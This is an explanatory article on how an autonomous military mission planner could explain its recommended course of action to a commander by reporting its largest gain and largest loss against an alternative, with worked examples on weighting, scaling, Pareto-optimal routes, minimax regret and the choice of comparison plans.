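# Explaining an autonomous planner's recommendation to a commander by its largest gain and largest loss

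## The planner, the commander and the choice between plans

An autonomous mission planner is software that produces candidate plans for how a military unit or an unmanned vehicle could carry out a task, compares them and recommends one. Armed forces call each complete candidate plan a course of action, shortened here to "plan". The commander has the authority to accept, change or reject a plan. The planner compares plans by criteria, which are properties it measures, such as time, fuel or chance of detection. A gain and loss summary is one way to explain the planner's recommendation. It gives the criterion on which the recommended plan most beats an alternative and the criterion on which it falls furthest short of that alternative.

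Suppose a commander must send ammunition to an outpost by unmanned vehicle. A ridge road takes 30 minutes, with a 40 percent chance that the enemy detects the vehicle. A track through a wooded valley takes 70 minutes, with a 10 percent chance of detection, and burns 8 litres more fuel. The planner recommends the valley. The summary would read roughly, "Compared with the ridge road, the valley track lowers the chance of detection by 30 percentage points and takes 40 minutes longer." It would omit the fuel, assuming the planner ranks 40 minutes as a bigger loss than 8 litres.

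These figures are hypothetical, but planners that make this trade-off exist. *ARGUS* (Soares and Grilo, 2025) describes one for unmanned ground vehicles. The planner uses terrain data, intelligence about probable threat locations, and the commander's priorities to produce a route that balances travel time against the risk of detection. An exercise with the Portuguese Army showed that vehicle control systems could use its routes.

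### How a staff compares plans

An automated planner does work that a commander's staff otherwise does by hand, and some of its weak points are easier to see when people do that work. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides military planning into four parts: analysing the mission, developing plans, analysing those plans through wargames or simulation, and deciding. Throughout this process, US Army staffs consider a standard set of factors called METT-TC: mission, enemy, terrain and weather, troops and support available, time available, and civil considerations.

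*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes the slow process of planning in an Army division of some 12,000 soldiers. The commander typically sketches at least three plans, and a staff of three or four then spends two to eight hours working out the plans in detail and testing them against what the enemy is likely to do.

Under the US Army's staff guide of December 2020, *ATP 5-0.2-1*, staffs discard any plan that needs more resources than are available, is not worth its cost or risk, does not solve the problem legally and ethically, hardly differs from the others, or is incomplete. They compare the remaining plans on criteria that the staff recommends and the commander approves. In Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a training script, the commander names the criteria before the wargame begins. These criteria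 include tempo, risk, logistics, political considerations and likely friendly casualties.

The Army guide offers several ways of doing the comparison, and each loses something:

- A staff can describe each plan's advantages and disadvantages in a few short sentences. This starts a conversation, but such lists are hard to compare under time pressure. A gain and loss summary is close to this method, cut down to one entry on each side.
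- A staff can rank the plans on each criterion and add up the ranks. This is easy but hides the size of the differences. With fuel and casualties as criteria, the guide points out, one gallon of fuel can end up equal to one casualty.
- A staff can give each plan a plus or a minus on each criterion and count them, which is fast but may oversimplify.
- A staff can give the worst plan on each criterion 0, the best 100 and the rest a proportionate score. The guide considers this better at capturing advantages and disadvantages. With only two plans, however, every criterion produces one 0 and one 100, and the method is no more informative than ranking.

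This is presumably why the guide also has staffs show the commander the raw figures and the definitions behind them. The commander then picks the plan that seems best, or may modify a plan or reject them all and have the staff start again.

### What an automated planner optimises

Software can examine many more possibilities than a staff can. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates and evaluates thousands of action alternatives for a single battalion. Not every planning tool searches for the best plan, though. Kott and colleagues' tool, CADET, expands a commander's sketch into as many as 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds, but they do not claim that the result is optimal.

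A planner that recommends the best of several plans needs a definition of "best" that a computer can calculate. Soares and Grilo divide the map into square cells, for example 25 metres across. The time to move between cells is the distance divided by the speed that the terrain allows. The risk in a cell is the probability of detection multiplied by the consequences of detection. That probability is 1 close to a threat and falls to zero at the edge of the threat's range. Since nobody knows exactly where the threats are, the software averages over their possible locations.

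That leaves two quantities, time and risk, in different units. The usual way to combine them is to give each criterion a weight, which expresses its importance, and add up the results. For the ammunition run, a simple score would be:

cost = minutes + *k* × (percentage points of detection)

The planner recommends the route with the lowest cost. If *k* is 2, the ridge road costs 30 + 80 = 110 and the valley track costs 70 + 20 = 90, so the planner recommends the valley track. If *k* is 1 and the terrain and enemy are the same, the costs are 70 and 80, so it recommends the ridge road. The recommendation changes at *k* = 4/3, where avoiding one percentage point of detection is worth 80 seconds of travel.

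*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) shows the same effect in a route planner that balances distance against human trust in the vehicle. The planner picks a longer route when all the weight is on trust, and a different one when the weights are equal.

A planner that adds up several criteria weights them even when nobody has entered any weights. Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, describe a US Army Research Laboratory planner for robotic combat vehicles. Its map has one layer of penalties for mobility, one for electromagnetic threats such as jammers and one for kinetic threats such as roadside bombs. A crew member selects the criteria, and the planner adds up the layers and finds the route with the lowest total penalty. Doubling every number in one layer has the same effect as doubling its weight, so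 whoever chose the scale of each layer also made a judgement about priorities.

### Pareto-optimal plans

Some comparisons do not depend on weights at all. Suppose the map offers two more routes to the outpost:

| Route | Travel time | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge road | 30 minutes | 40% |
| Quarry track | 55 minutes | 30% |
| Valley track | 70 minutes | 10% |
| River road | 75 minutes | 15% |

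The river road is slower and more exposed than the valley track, so on these two criteria no commander has a reason to take it, whatever their priorities. The other three routes are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative to any of them is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The choice among them depends on the commander's priorities. *A Pareto Optimal D* Search Algorithm for Multiobjective Path Planning* (2015) states that moving from one such solution to another always means sacrificing one objective to gain in another.

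This is why a summary with one gain and one loss suits the problem. If the recommended plan and the alternative are both Pareto-optimal and differ on some criterion, there is always at least one gain and one loss to report. But if the alternative is the river road, the valley track has no loss to report, and the summary makes the recommendation look as if it has no drawbacks. The summary therefore depends heavily on the comparison set, the alternatives against which the planner measures its recommendation.

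*Evasive path planning under surveillance uncertainty* (2018), which deals with avoiding enemy observers, notes that a path with the best weighted score is guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal as long as every weight is above zero. However, some Pareto-optimal paths don't have the best score under any weights. In the example, the quarry track beats the ridge road only if *k* is above 2.5 and beats the valley track only if *k* is below 0.75, so no value of *k* selects it. Yet it could easily be the right choice. If the outpost needs its ammunition within the hour, the quarry track is the least exposed route that gets it there in time.

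A planner can find such a route by treating one criterion as a limit instead of weighting it. In one of their problems, Soares and Grilo find the lowest-risk path within a time budget. *A bi-criteria path planning algorithm for robotics applications* (2015) minimises distance while capping exposure to enemy observers.

### Why a bare recommendation is hard to check

A commander who hears only "take the valley" does not know that the advice depends on valuing a percentage point of detection risk at more than 80 seconds, and might value it at less. Perelman and colleagues cite a 2012 study of infantry company commanders, who mostly planned by rules of thumb and could reach vastly different assessments of the same situation. In their own earlier work on route planning, mixed groups of people and algorithms settled on two to six types of route, each of which might be reasonable under some weighting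 of the criteria. A planner with fixed weights can match the priorities of only some of these people.

Human staffs have the same problem. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, proposes that Army planners compare plans by how much each reduces the most serious risks, and select the one with the least total risk. Planners must give risks to the mission more weight than risks to the force, but how much more is "completely at the planner's discretion." Army Chemical Review (2016) cautions that the inputs to a staff's decision matrix are largely subjective, and that commanders cannot simply rely on the matrix's results.

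The planner's model may also lack something the commander knows. A patrol may have cleared the enemy observation post above the ridge road an hour ago, in which case the 40 percent figure is out of date. Some considerations never enter the calculation. Brender recommends leaving out whatever planners cannot quantify, such as public sentiment or the enemy's resolve, while accepting that these things are real.

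A gain and loss summary helps with some of this. A commander with a one-hour deadline who reads "forty minutes longer" can start adding up the journey time. A commander who has heard from the patrol can question "thirty points less likely to be detected". But the summary covers only what the planner measures. If the valley track runs through a village whose leaders have asked the army to stay away, and the planner has no criterion for that, the summary will not mention it.

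Reporting everything is a poor alternative. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US military, criticises "soliloquies", long accounts of a system's entire reasoning that contain more than the listener wants or can follow. It also judges that people under heavy workload generally cannot absorb long explanations, and that these belong in quieter periods, such as before a decision on a recommended plan.

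A contrastive explanation answers "why this plan and not that one?" and can be shorter because it leaves out whatever the two plans have in common. Garlan (2021), in *Model Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, includes contrast among the elements of a planner's explanation, along with the goal, the chosen plan, its expected results, the reasonable alternatives and the consequences of changing the priorities. The gain and loss summary is a very short contrastive explanation. It shows the commander what the planner traded but omits Garlan's last element, so the commander does not learn how close the planner came to recommending a different plan.

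### Three levels of transparency

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida developed a framework for deciding what a person needs to see. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define agent transparency as the quality of an interface that lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. "Agent" here covers software planners as well as robots. Their model has three levels:

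- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. In the example, this is the valley track drawn on a map.
- Level 2 is why: the agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account. The report explicitly places trade-offs between alternatives here.
- Level 3 is what the agent expects to happen: predicted consequences, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

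A gain and loss summary includes information from levels 2 and 3. The planner's decision to accept a slower journey for a safer one is level 2 information. The 30 percentage points and the 40 minutes are forecasts, which belong to level 3. The summary omits another part of level 3, the uncertainty of those forecasts, so a detection estimate based on this morning's reconnaissance would look the same as one based on last month's.

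Chen and colleagues do not think an interface always needs all three levels. They suggest that an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome when time is short. On that view, an interface can drop the reasons first, which is somewhat awkward for a summary meant mainly to show a trade-off.

### Appropriate reliance

The purpose of transparency in this model is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a recommendation when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues separate five outcomes:

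| Recommendation | Operator's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use |
| Right | Overrides it | Disuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it and corrects it | Proper disuse |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it but makes a wrong change | Error |

If the ammunition has to arrive within the hour, the valley track is the wrong recommendation. Accepting it would be misuse, and switching to the quarry track would be proper disuse. Switching to the river road would be an error, even though the commander would be right to overrule the planner.

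A good explanation should not always make people more trusting. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency. If the operator can see that a system is unreliable, showing more should lower trust. They presented this in 2014 as a design goal, not an experimental result, and called for empirical comparisons of transparent interfaces. But in research reviewed by the National Academies, explanations have increased people's trust in automated systems, at the risk of over-reliance, even when they gave people no meaningful new information.

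## How the largest gain and the largest loss are calculated

The planner compares its recommended plan with an alternative on each criterion. Because the criteria have different units, it divides each difference by a reference amount for that criterion. This lets it determine, for example, whether 40 extra minutes is a larger loss than 8 extra litres of fuel. It then reports the largest resulting number in the plan's favour and the largest against it. The reference amount and the alternative are hard to choose, and either can change which gain and loss the planner reports to the commander.

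### A worked example

This example compares four plans for a reconnaissance task, using hypothetical figures. Quality points measure how well a plan would do the job, so more is better. On the other three criteria, less is better.

| Plan | Quality points | Minutes | Gallons of fuel | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (recommended) | 45 | 30 | 12 | 20% |
| A | 50 | 20 | 10 | 45% |
| B | 30 | 32 | 11 | 15% |
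| C | 15 | 25 | 12 | 20% |

Suppose that in tasks of this kind quality runs from 10 to 60 points, time from 15 to 45 minutes, fuel from 5 to 22 gallons and detection from 5 to 60 percent. The ranges are then 50 points, 30 minutes, 17 gallons and 55 percentage points. The signed difference on criterion *i* is:

*d*ᵢ = (recommended plan's advantage on *i*) ÷ (range of *i*)

The advantage *d*ᵢ is negative where the recommended plan is worse. R is 25 percentage points less likely to be detected than A, so its advantage on detection is 25/55, or +0.45. R is also 10 minutes slower, so its advantage on time is −10/30, or −0.33. The largest gain is the maximum *d*ᵢ and the largest loss is the minimum.

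| R compared with | Quality | Time | Fuel | Detection | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | −0.33 | −0.12 | +0.45 | −0.10 |
| B | +0.30 | +0.07 | −0.06 | −0.09 | +0.22 |
| C | +0.60 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 | +0.43 |

If all four criteria matter equally, A is a better plan than R, because R's three losses against A add up to more than its one gain. The summary would still make R sound like a good trade. It would read, "25 percentage points less likely to be detected, 10 minutes slower," which shows a gain bigger than the loss and leaves out R's small losses on fuel and quality.

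The sum matters because the planner adds up weighted criteria, as it did for the ammunition run. Ouerdane (2026), in a talk on explaining decisions, calls this the additive utility model:

*U*(*a*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*a*)

Here *u*ᵢ(*a*) is the value of plan *a* on criterion *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that criterion's weight. The difference between two plans' scores is therefore the sum of *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ over all criteria.

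A planner that recommends R must be giving detection extra weight. If detection counts double, R's difference from A becomes 0.91 − 0.55 = +0.36, and R ranks first of the four. R overtakes A once detection counts about 1.21 times as much as each of the other criteria, and B overtakes R at about 3.39 times. The summary is the same at all of these weights.

This way of comparing options is called multi-criteria decision analysis, and both soldiers and civil servants use it. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* lists the usual steps: identify the options, tabulate their performance, check whether any option dominates another, weight the criteria, calculate overall values and test how sensitive the result is. A gain and loss summary takes two differences from the performance table and leaves out the weights, the overall values and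 the sensitivity test.

### How much two numbers can prove

With two criteria, the largest gain and the largest loss make up the whole comparison. With more, the reader knows only that each unreported difference lies between those two. In the worst case, every unreported difference is a loss as large as the reported one. So with *n* equally weighted criteria, the reader can be sure from these two figures that the recommended plan is better only if the gain is more than *n* − 1 times the loss.

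With four criteria, the largest gain must be more than three times the largest loss to guarantee that R has the higher total. R passes this test against B (0.30 to 0.09) and C (0.60 to 0.17). It fails against A, where a gain of 0.45 and a loss of 0.33 could give any total from −0.55 to +1.03. With ten criteria, the gain would have to be more than nine times the loss, which must be rare among plans good enough to reach a commander.

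*Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2017) explains an additive model's preferences through a chain of simpler swaps. It shows that in general there is no limit on how long the chain may need to be, although it stays short when each criterion can take only two values. An explanation fixed at two items is therefore probably not always sufficient.

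One response is to let the explanation's length vary. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, does this for agents that learn by trial and reward. It compares single actions instead of whole plans, but the same arithmetic works for plans. The method calculates the signed difference between two actions on each type of reward and adds up all the losses. The explanation then contains the smallest set of gains that outweighs that total, taking the largest gains first, and the smallest set of losses that makes every one of those gains necessary.

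With detection counted double, R's gain over A on detection is 0.91 and its losses total 0.55. That gain alone outweighs the losses, and time is the only loss that has to be reported with it. The method therefore reports the same gain and loss as the summary, but the commander can now rely on the gain outweighing all the losses combined, including the unreported ones. At equal weights the method gives no explanation, because no set of R's gains outweighs its losses to A.

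If detection counts triple, the comparison with B is much closer. R's gain on quality (0.30) no longer outweighs its combined losses on detection and fuel (0.33), so the explanation has to include both losses and the small gain on time as well. It then covers all four criteria, so the method hasn't shortened it. A planner limited to one gain and one loss would report only quality and detection, and the commander couldn't tell that the choice was nearly a tie.

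*Explaining Results of Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Erwig and Kumar, 2022) applies the same idea to choosing a car. Its model recommends a BMW over a Honda, although the Honda is cheaper and uses less fuel. The weighted differences are +0.07 for safety, +0.03 for comfort, −0.03 for fuel efficiency and −0.01 for price. The losses add up to 0.04, which the paper calls the barrier. The gain in safety alone is larger than the barrier, so the explanation cites safety and leaves out comfort. A summary of the largest gain and largest loss would reasonably pair safety with fuel efficiency, but it would not show that safety also makes up for the price.

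These methods have a rule for what goes into an explanation. *A general framework for explaining the results of a multi-attribute preference model* criticises earlier research for selecting arguments without formal justification. Reporting the largest gain and the largest loss is open to the same criticism, unless the planner also checks that the gain is sufficient.

The differences must also describe a single course of events. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that one learning method estimated each type of reward as if the agent would later act to maximise that type alone. In a small grid world, an agent standing directly below a treasure chest kept walking into a wall. Its estimates for that move counted both the treasure and gold it could fetch later, although it would never collect both. A mission planner would make a similar mistake if it assumed full speed when forecasting travel time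 and a crawl when forecasting the chance of detection, because even if each figure were right, no execution of the plan would produce both.

### Fixed ranges and local ranges

The ranges in the example are fixed in advance. Many methods instead use the best and worst values among the plans being compared, as the Army's staff guide does for its 0-to-100 scores. Shaikh and Goodrich's *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent* scales robot paths the same way, from 0 to 1. This is convenient because nobody has to decide what a typical mission looks like.

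Local scaling can also make a small difference look like the largest loss. Among R, A, B and C, fuel runs only from 10 to 12 gallons, so the local range is 2 gallons. R's fuel difference from A becomes −2/2, or −1.00, while its time difference becomes −10/12, or −0.83. The planner would report two gallons of fuel as the largest loss and leave out the ten minutes. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) criticises conventional local scales because they tend to overemphasise small differences.

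Local ranges also let a useless plan change the result. Suppose the comparison also includes a plan D with 10 quality points, 30 minutes, 22 gallons and a 30 percent chance of detection. D is useless because R takes the same time and is better on everything else. But D widens the fuel range to 12 gallons, which shrinks R's fuel loss relative to A from 1.00 to 0.17, so the reported loss switches from fuel to time.

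Adding D to the set can even change the recommendation. With detection counted double and local ranges, A scores 0.31 more than R before D is added and 0.54 less afterwards, although neither R nor A has changed. Morton shows a similar reversal of rankings in project portfolios when analysts give the worst project a value of 0.

This happens because a weight means little without the range it applies to. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, which is UK government guidance, recommends "swing weighting", where the weight also reflects how much the best and worst options differ on that criterion. Cutting the fuel range from 17 gallons to 2 without lowering the weight makes each gallon 8.5 times as important. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* describes the general problem that, with the weights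 held constant, the ranking depends on the choice of scoring scale.

*Finding Dominant Plans Using Plan Evaluation Criteria* (Usbeck, Regli and colleagues, 2009) describes a planner for finding roadside bombs that compares plans on criteria such as cost, time, network bandwidth and accuracy. For each criterion, the planner stores a "theoretic" range, specified in advance, and an "effective" range, which covers the values found so far and can widen as the search goes on. A summary based on the effective range could therefore give a different largest loss after ten minutes of searching than after one, even if the recommended plan and the alternative were the same. The theoretic range is safer for a summary, provided someone sets it sensibly.

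### Ratios and the Army's Comparator Display

Another method is to scale by the best value instead of the range. Where more is better, Erwig and Kumar divide each option's value by the highest value in the set. Where less is better, they divide the lowest value in the set by the option's value. A ratio is easy to understand, but it depends on where the scale's zero is.

With this scaling and equal weights, R's gain over A on detection is 0.42 and its loss on time is 0.33. If the same risk is expressed as the chance of escaping detection, which is 80 percent for R and 55 percent for A, the gain drops to 0.29, less than the loss on time. Range scaling would not be affected, because the gap is 25 percentage points either way.

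The US Army Research Laboratory's Comparator Display, built to work with the route planner for robotic combat vehicles that Perelman and colleagues describe, uses a ratio of this kind. It plots several routes as points on a vertical scale for each criterion, with better outcomes higher up. For each route it adds up the cost along the way, *x*, and calculates the height of the point:

*f*(*x*) = (2 − *x*/min *x*) + |min(2 − *x*/min *x*)|

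The term min *x* is the lowest cost among the routes. The second part is the same for every route and is meant to set the baseline. Take the times of R, A and C: 30, 20 and 25 minutes. Dividing by the lowest gives 1.5, 1 and 1.25. Subtracting these from 2 gives 0.5, 1 and 0.75. The smallest of the three is 0.5, and adding it to each gives heights of 1.0, 1.5 and 1.25. The same steps for fuel and detection give:

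| Plan | Time | Fuel | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| A | 1.50 | 1.80 | 0 |
| C | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.25 |

Within one column, each gap can be read as the difference in cost divided by the lowest cost, so R's lead over A on detection is 25/20, or 1.25. The heights are harder to interpret across columns. For example, R ties for the best chance of detection and the worst fuel use, yet its point is higher for fuel.

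The worst route is plotted at 0 only when it costs at least twice as much as the best. For closer routes, the smallest value in the formula is already positive, and adding it raises every point further. Subtracting the smallest value, instead of adding its absolute value, would always put the worst route at 0. Perelman and colleagues write that the vertical axis needs to be consistent from one use to the next, but the published formula doesn't keep it consistent.

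To find the largest gain and loss on this display, a reader should therefore compare the gaps and ignore the heights. Even the gaps can mislead when the lowest cost is close to zero. Detection chances of 1 and 3 percent have a gap of 2.0, while chances of 20 and 45 percent have a gap of only 1.25. If one route has no chance of detection, the formula divides by zero.

An earlier version measured every criterion against the shortest route. Volunteers who tried it found the scale hard to understand, so the designers switched to measuring each criterion against its lowest cost. Their published trial used the earlier version, so its results are not evidence about this formula.

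### Weights and the threshold for "notable"

A planner can pick the largest gain and the largest loss from the plain differences *d*ᵢ, which show where two plans differ most, or from the weighted differences *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, which show what contributed most to the recommendation. Erwig and Kumar build their explanations from contributions to the overall score, as do Juozapaitis and colleagues.

Weighting the factors can change the summary. If fuel counts three times as much as time, R's weighted loss to A is 0.35 on fuel and 0.33 on time, so the weighted summary gives two gallons of fuel as the largest loss. A commander may find that absurd, and might then discover that the planner is still using the fuel priorities from last month's mission. The plain summary would give ten minutes as the largest loss, which would not reveal the problem. But a commander who hears "two gallons" without the weights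 may assume that the plans are almost identical. Weighted selection works best when the weights are visible. Perelman and colleagues want operators to see how the agent weights each factor and to be able to change the weights.

A difference may also be too small to mention. R's largest loss to B is 5 percentage points of detection, or 0.09. Presenting that as a notable sacrifice would make the choice between R and B seem harder than it is.

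Carenini and Moore (1999), in *Tailoring Evaluative Arguments to User's Preferences*, proposed a test for choosing which features to mention when software describes houses to buyers. The test measures how far each feature raises a house's score above that of the worst possible house and how far it lowers the score below that of the best possible house, then takes the larger of the two. The description includes a feature only if this number is an outlier compared with those of the other features. In their example, the software strongly recommends a house but lists its distance from a shopping area as a drawback.

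A threshold makes it easier to miss small losses that add up. If the planner ignores everything below 0.15, it leaves out R's losses to A on fuel (0.12) and quality (0.10). These total 0.22, and at equal weights they are why A is the better plan. A planner that uses a threshold should apply it to the total of what it leaves out as well as to each item.

### Which alternative to compare with

Erwig and Kumar compare the winner with the runner-up because the closest decision most needs explaining. When detection counts double, the runner-up to R is B, and the summary becomes "15 more quality points, 5 percentage points more likely to be detected." Detection, which was R's largest gain over A, is its largest loss to B. A commander who sees only the second comparison could conclude that the planner gives detection little weight, when it gives detection twice the weight of anything else.

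The planner could also compare R with each alternative in turn. For the example this takes three pairs:

- **Against A:** 25 percentage points less likely to be detected, 10 minutes slower.
- **Against B:** 15 more quality points, 5 percentage points more likely to be detected.
- **Against C:** 30 more quality points, 5 minutes slower.

This is accurate and still fairly short, but with twenty alternatives it would be unreadable.

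Pooling gives a shorter summary. The planner reports the largest gain over any alternative together with the largest loss to any alternative. Using the plain differences, the largest gain is 0.60 on quality, over C, and the largest loss is 0.33 on time, to A. The summary would read, "30 more quality points, 10 minutes slower."

No alternative offers that exchange. A commander who decides that ten minutes matter more than 30 quality points will look for a plan that is faster but lower in quality. But the plan that saves ten minutes, A, has more quality points than R. A is 25 percentage points worse than R on detection, which the pooled summary leaves out. When detection is counted double, the weighted version takes both its gain and its loss from A only by chance.

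Pooling also makes it easy to inflate the largest gain. Adding plan D raises R's largest gain on quality from 30 points to 35, even with fixed ranges. Any planner that generates a few very poor alternatives will make its recommendation look better, even if it wasn't designed to deceive.

### Minimax regret

The pooled loss is useful when the planner doesn't know the commander's weights, only that they are positive and add up to 1. The regret of choosing R is the amount by which the best alternative outscores it under the commander's true weights. A minimax-regret planner recommends the plan whose greatest possible regret is lowest.

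The difference between two plans' scores is now a weighted average of the differences on each criterion, and an average can't exceed its largest component. The regret is therefore greatest when nearly all the weight falls on the criterion where the plan is furthest behind. That makes the greatest possible regret equal to the largest pooled loss. For the four plans, it comes to:

| Plan | Greatest possible regret | Criterion | Best plan on that criterion |
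|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.33 | Time | A |
| B | 0.40 | Quality and time (tied) | A |
| A | 0.55 | Detection | B |
| C | 0.70 | Quality | A |

R has the lowest maximum regret, so a planner could recommend it without giving detection extra weight. The statement "at most 10 minutes slower than any alternative" would then be a true and relevant part of the explanation. The pooled gain would not be relevant, because minimax regret doesn't use it.

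Shaikh and Goodrich's method for ranking robot paths is similar. The method represents a person's intent as target levels for stealth, speed and safety. The software lowers the targets in small steps until some path meets all of them, and it ranks paths by how far the targets must drop for each path to meet them. If the person sets every target to the best available result, the drop a path needs equals its largest loss, to within one step.

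Scaling also affects this rule. With local ranges, each of the four plans in the example is worst, or tied for worst, on at least one criterion, so all four have a greatest possible regret of 1 and the rule ranks them equally.

### Expected differences and rare disasters

So far each plan has had one number per criterion. For travel time or losses, that number is usually an average over many possible outcomes. R's 30 minutes might mean that R always takes about 30 minutes. It might also mean that R takes 22 minutes if a bridge is standing and 102 if it is down, with a one in ten chance that it is down. The average is 30 in both cases, so the summary is the same, but a commander with an hour to spare would want to know if there was a one in ten chance of taking 102 minutes.

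Reporting the worst case as well doesn't entirely fix this. Suppose A has a similar weakness, a stream that floods one time in ten:

| Situation | Probability | R | A | R compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge up, no flood | 80% | 22 min | 12 min | 10 min slower |
| Bridge down | 10% | 102 min | 12 min | 90 min slower |
| Flood | 10% | 22 min | 92 min | 70 min faster |

R is 10 minutes slower than A, both on average and when their worst cases are compared (102 minutes for R and 92 for A). Neither figure shows that the choice depends mostly on the bridge and the stream, which a scout could check. To find that out, the planner has to compare the plans in each situation. This situation-by-situation comparison is also the more traditional form of minimax regret, in which the unknown is the state of the world rather than the commander's weights.

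A chance of detection can leave out the same kind of uncertainty if it is an average over possible enemy positions, as in Soares and Grilo's planner. An average of 20 percent could mean a moderate risk wherever the enemy is, or near-certain detection if the enemy holds one particular hill out of five. The commander would learn much more if the explanation also gave the probability of the severe outcome and its trigger ("one chance in ten of taking over 100 minutes, if the bridge is down") than if it added a second average.

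### The closest published explanation, and a fuller summary

No published planner interface appears to report exactly one largest gain and one largest loss. The closest is in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020), where a planner guides a robot through a building and balances travel time, collisions and intrusion into occupied rooms. For each criterion that could be better, the planner finds a Pareto-optimal alternative that improves it, then fills in a template with what the alternative would improve, what it would worsen, and by how much in each case. The template ends with the statement that the improvement "is not worth" the deterioration. In one example, the alternative route would be 5 minutes shorter but would raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4.

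Unlike a gain and loss summary, this approach includes all the differences from each alternative, not just the largest. It also always refers to a named plan, which the robot shows on a map, so it can't combine a gain over one alternative with a loss to another. The designers can require a minimum improvement so that the robot doesn't discuss alternatives almost identical to its own route. If nothing can improve a criterion, the robot says that the value is already the best possible.

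Minutes and collisions are easy to report, but intrusiveness is a penalty score that the designers made up, and Sukkerd and colleagues judged that a total would mean nothing to a user. Their robot instead reports how many places it would pass through where it is "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive". The quality points in the worked example need the same treatment, because a commander who doesn't know what a point represents can't make use of "five fewer quality points".

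Their explanations have the weakness described above because they compare expected values. An extra 0.4 expected collisions could be a 40 percent chance of one collision or a 4 percent chance of ten. The template also omits the weights, so it shows that the robot judged a trade not worthwhile, but not how close the judgement was.

A fuller summary for the worked example could read:

> Compared with plan A, plan R is 25 percentage points less likely to be detected and takes 10 minutes longer. It also uses 2 more gallons of fuel and scores 5 points lower on quality. The ranking gives detection double weight. Plan A would rank first if reducing the chance of detection by one percentage point were worth less than about 40 seconds.

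Because the summary names A, the commander knows what is available in exchange, and adding a hopeless plan such as D can't inflate the gain. Natural units keep the figures the same whatever scale the planner uses internally. A change of scale could still alter which loss comes first, but this hardly matters because all the differences are listed. The weight and the 40-second threshold let the commander check the ranking against their own priorities, which restores the sensitivity test that the short summary leaves out.

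With a dozen criteria, listing every difference would take too long, but the planner could give the total of the remaining differences in one sentence, however many criteria it covers. R's losses to A on fuel and quality total 0.22, which at the planner's weights is equivalent to about six and a half minutes. The planner could therefore say, "The smaller differences count against R as much as another six and a half minutes."

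The fuller version still compares whole missions. Every calculation here counts ten extra minutes behind friendly lines the same as ten extra minutes within sight of the enemy, even though a commander might accept the first and refuse the second. Park and colleagues argue that a planning system should also show commanders in which phases a plan's advantages and disadvantages arise.

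## How planners find alternatives worth comparing

A planner can state a gain and a loss only by comparing its recommendation with another plan, and the choice of that plan largely decides what the summary says. On the ammunition run, the recommended valley track takes 70 minutes with a 10 percent chance of detection. The other three roads produce three different summaries:

| Alternative | What the valley track gains | What it loses |
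|---|---|---|
| Ridge road | 30 percentage points less likely to be detected | 40 minutes |
| Quarry track | 20 percentage points less likely to be detected | 15 minutes |
| River road | 5 percentage points less likely to be detected, 5 minutes faster | Nothing |

All three are accurate, but the first makes safety seem to require a large sacrifice, the second makes that sacrifice seem small, and the third suggests that there is nothing to decide.

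A real map has too many routes to list, so only a few can be compared. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) warn in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* that if the comparison set covers the possibilities poorly, the top-ranked option may only be the best of an incomplete set. The commander can name an alternative, or the planner can search for one that improves a particular criterion or generate a varied set.

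### Alternatives that the commander names

The most direct method is to ask the person who doubts the plan what they would have done instead. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) turn the person's question into a restriction on the planner, run the planner again and compare the two plans.

Their example has two rovers that must photograph an object, sample rock and soil, and transmit the results. The planner's schedule takes 53 time units, and Rover0 collects the rock. A user who asks why Rover0 does this probably wants to know what would happen otherwise, since the schedule already shows that Rover0 needs the sample to transmit the data later. So the researchers removed Rover0's sampling action from the planner's options and ran the planner again. In the new schedule, Rover1 did everything, which took 63 units.

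The user might then ask why Rover1 has to do everything. When the researchers forced the planner to include at least one action by Rover0, it sent Rover0 to the rock but left all the work to Rover1. They then also required Rover0 to achieve one of the mission's goals without sampling the rock. The planner found no schedule, because Rover0 cannot reach the soil site and does not carry the right camera. Replanning showed that the user's idea failed, but the researchers had to read the problem definition to find out why.

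This comparison covers only duration, so it shows a gain of 10 time units and no loss. Yet the slower schedule leaves Rover0 free for other work, which a commander might value. To summarise gains and losses, the planner would have to measure both plans on every criterion. Fox and colleagues recognise that the choice of measure matters, since one plan may be longer but cheaper. They add that several planners can minimise duration in complex problems, but almost none can optimise anything else, such as total cost.

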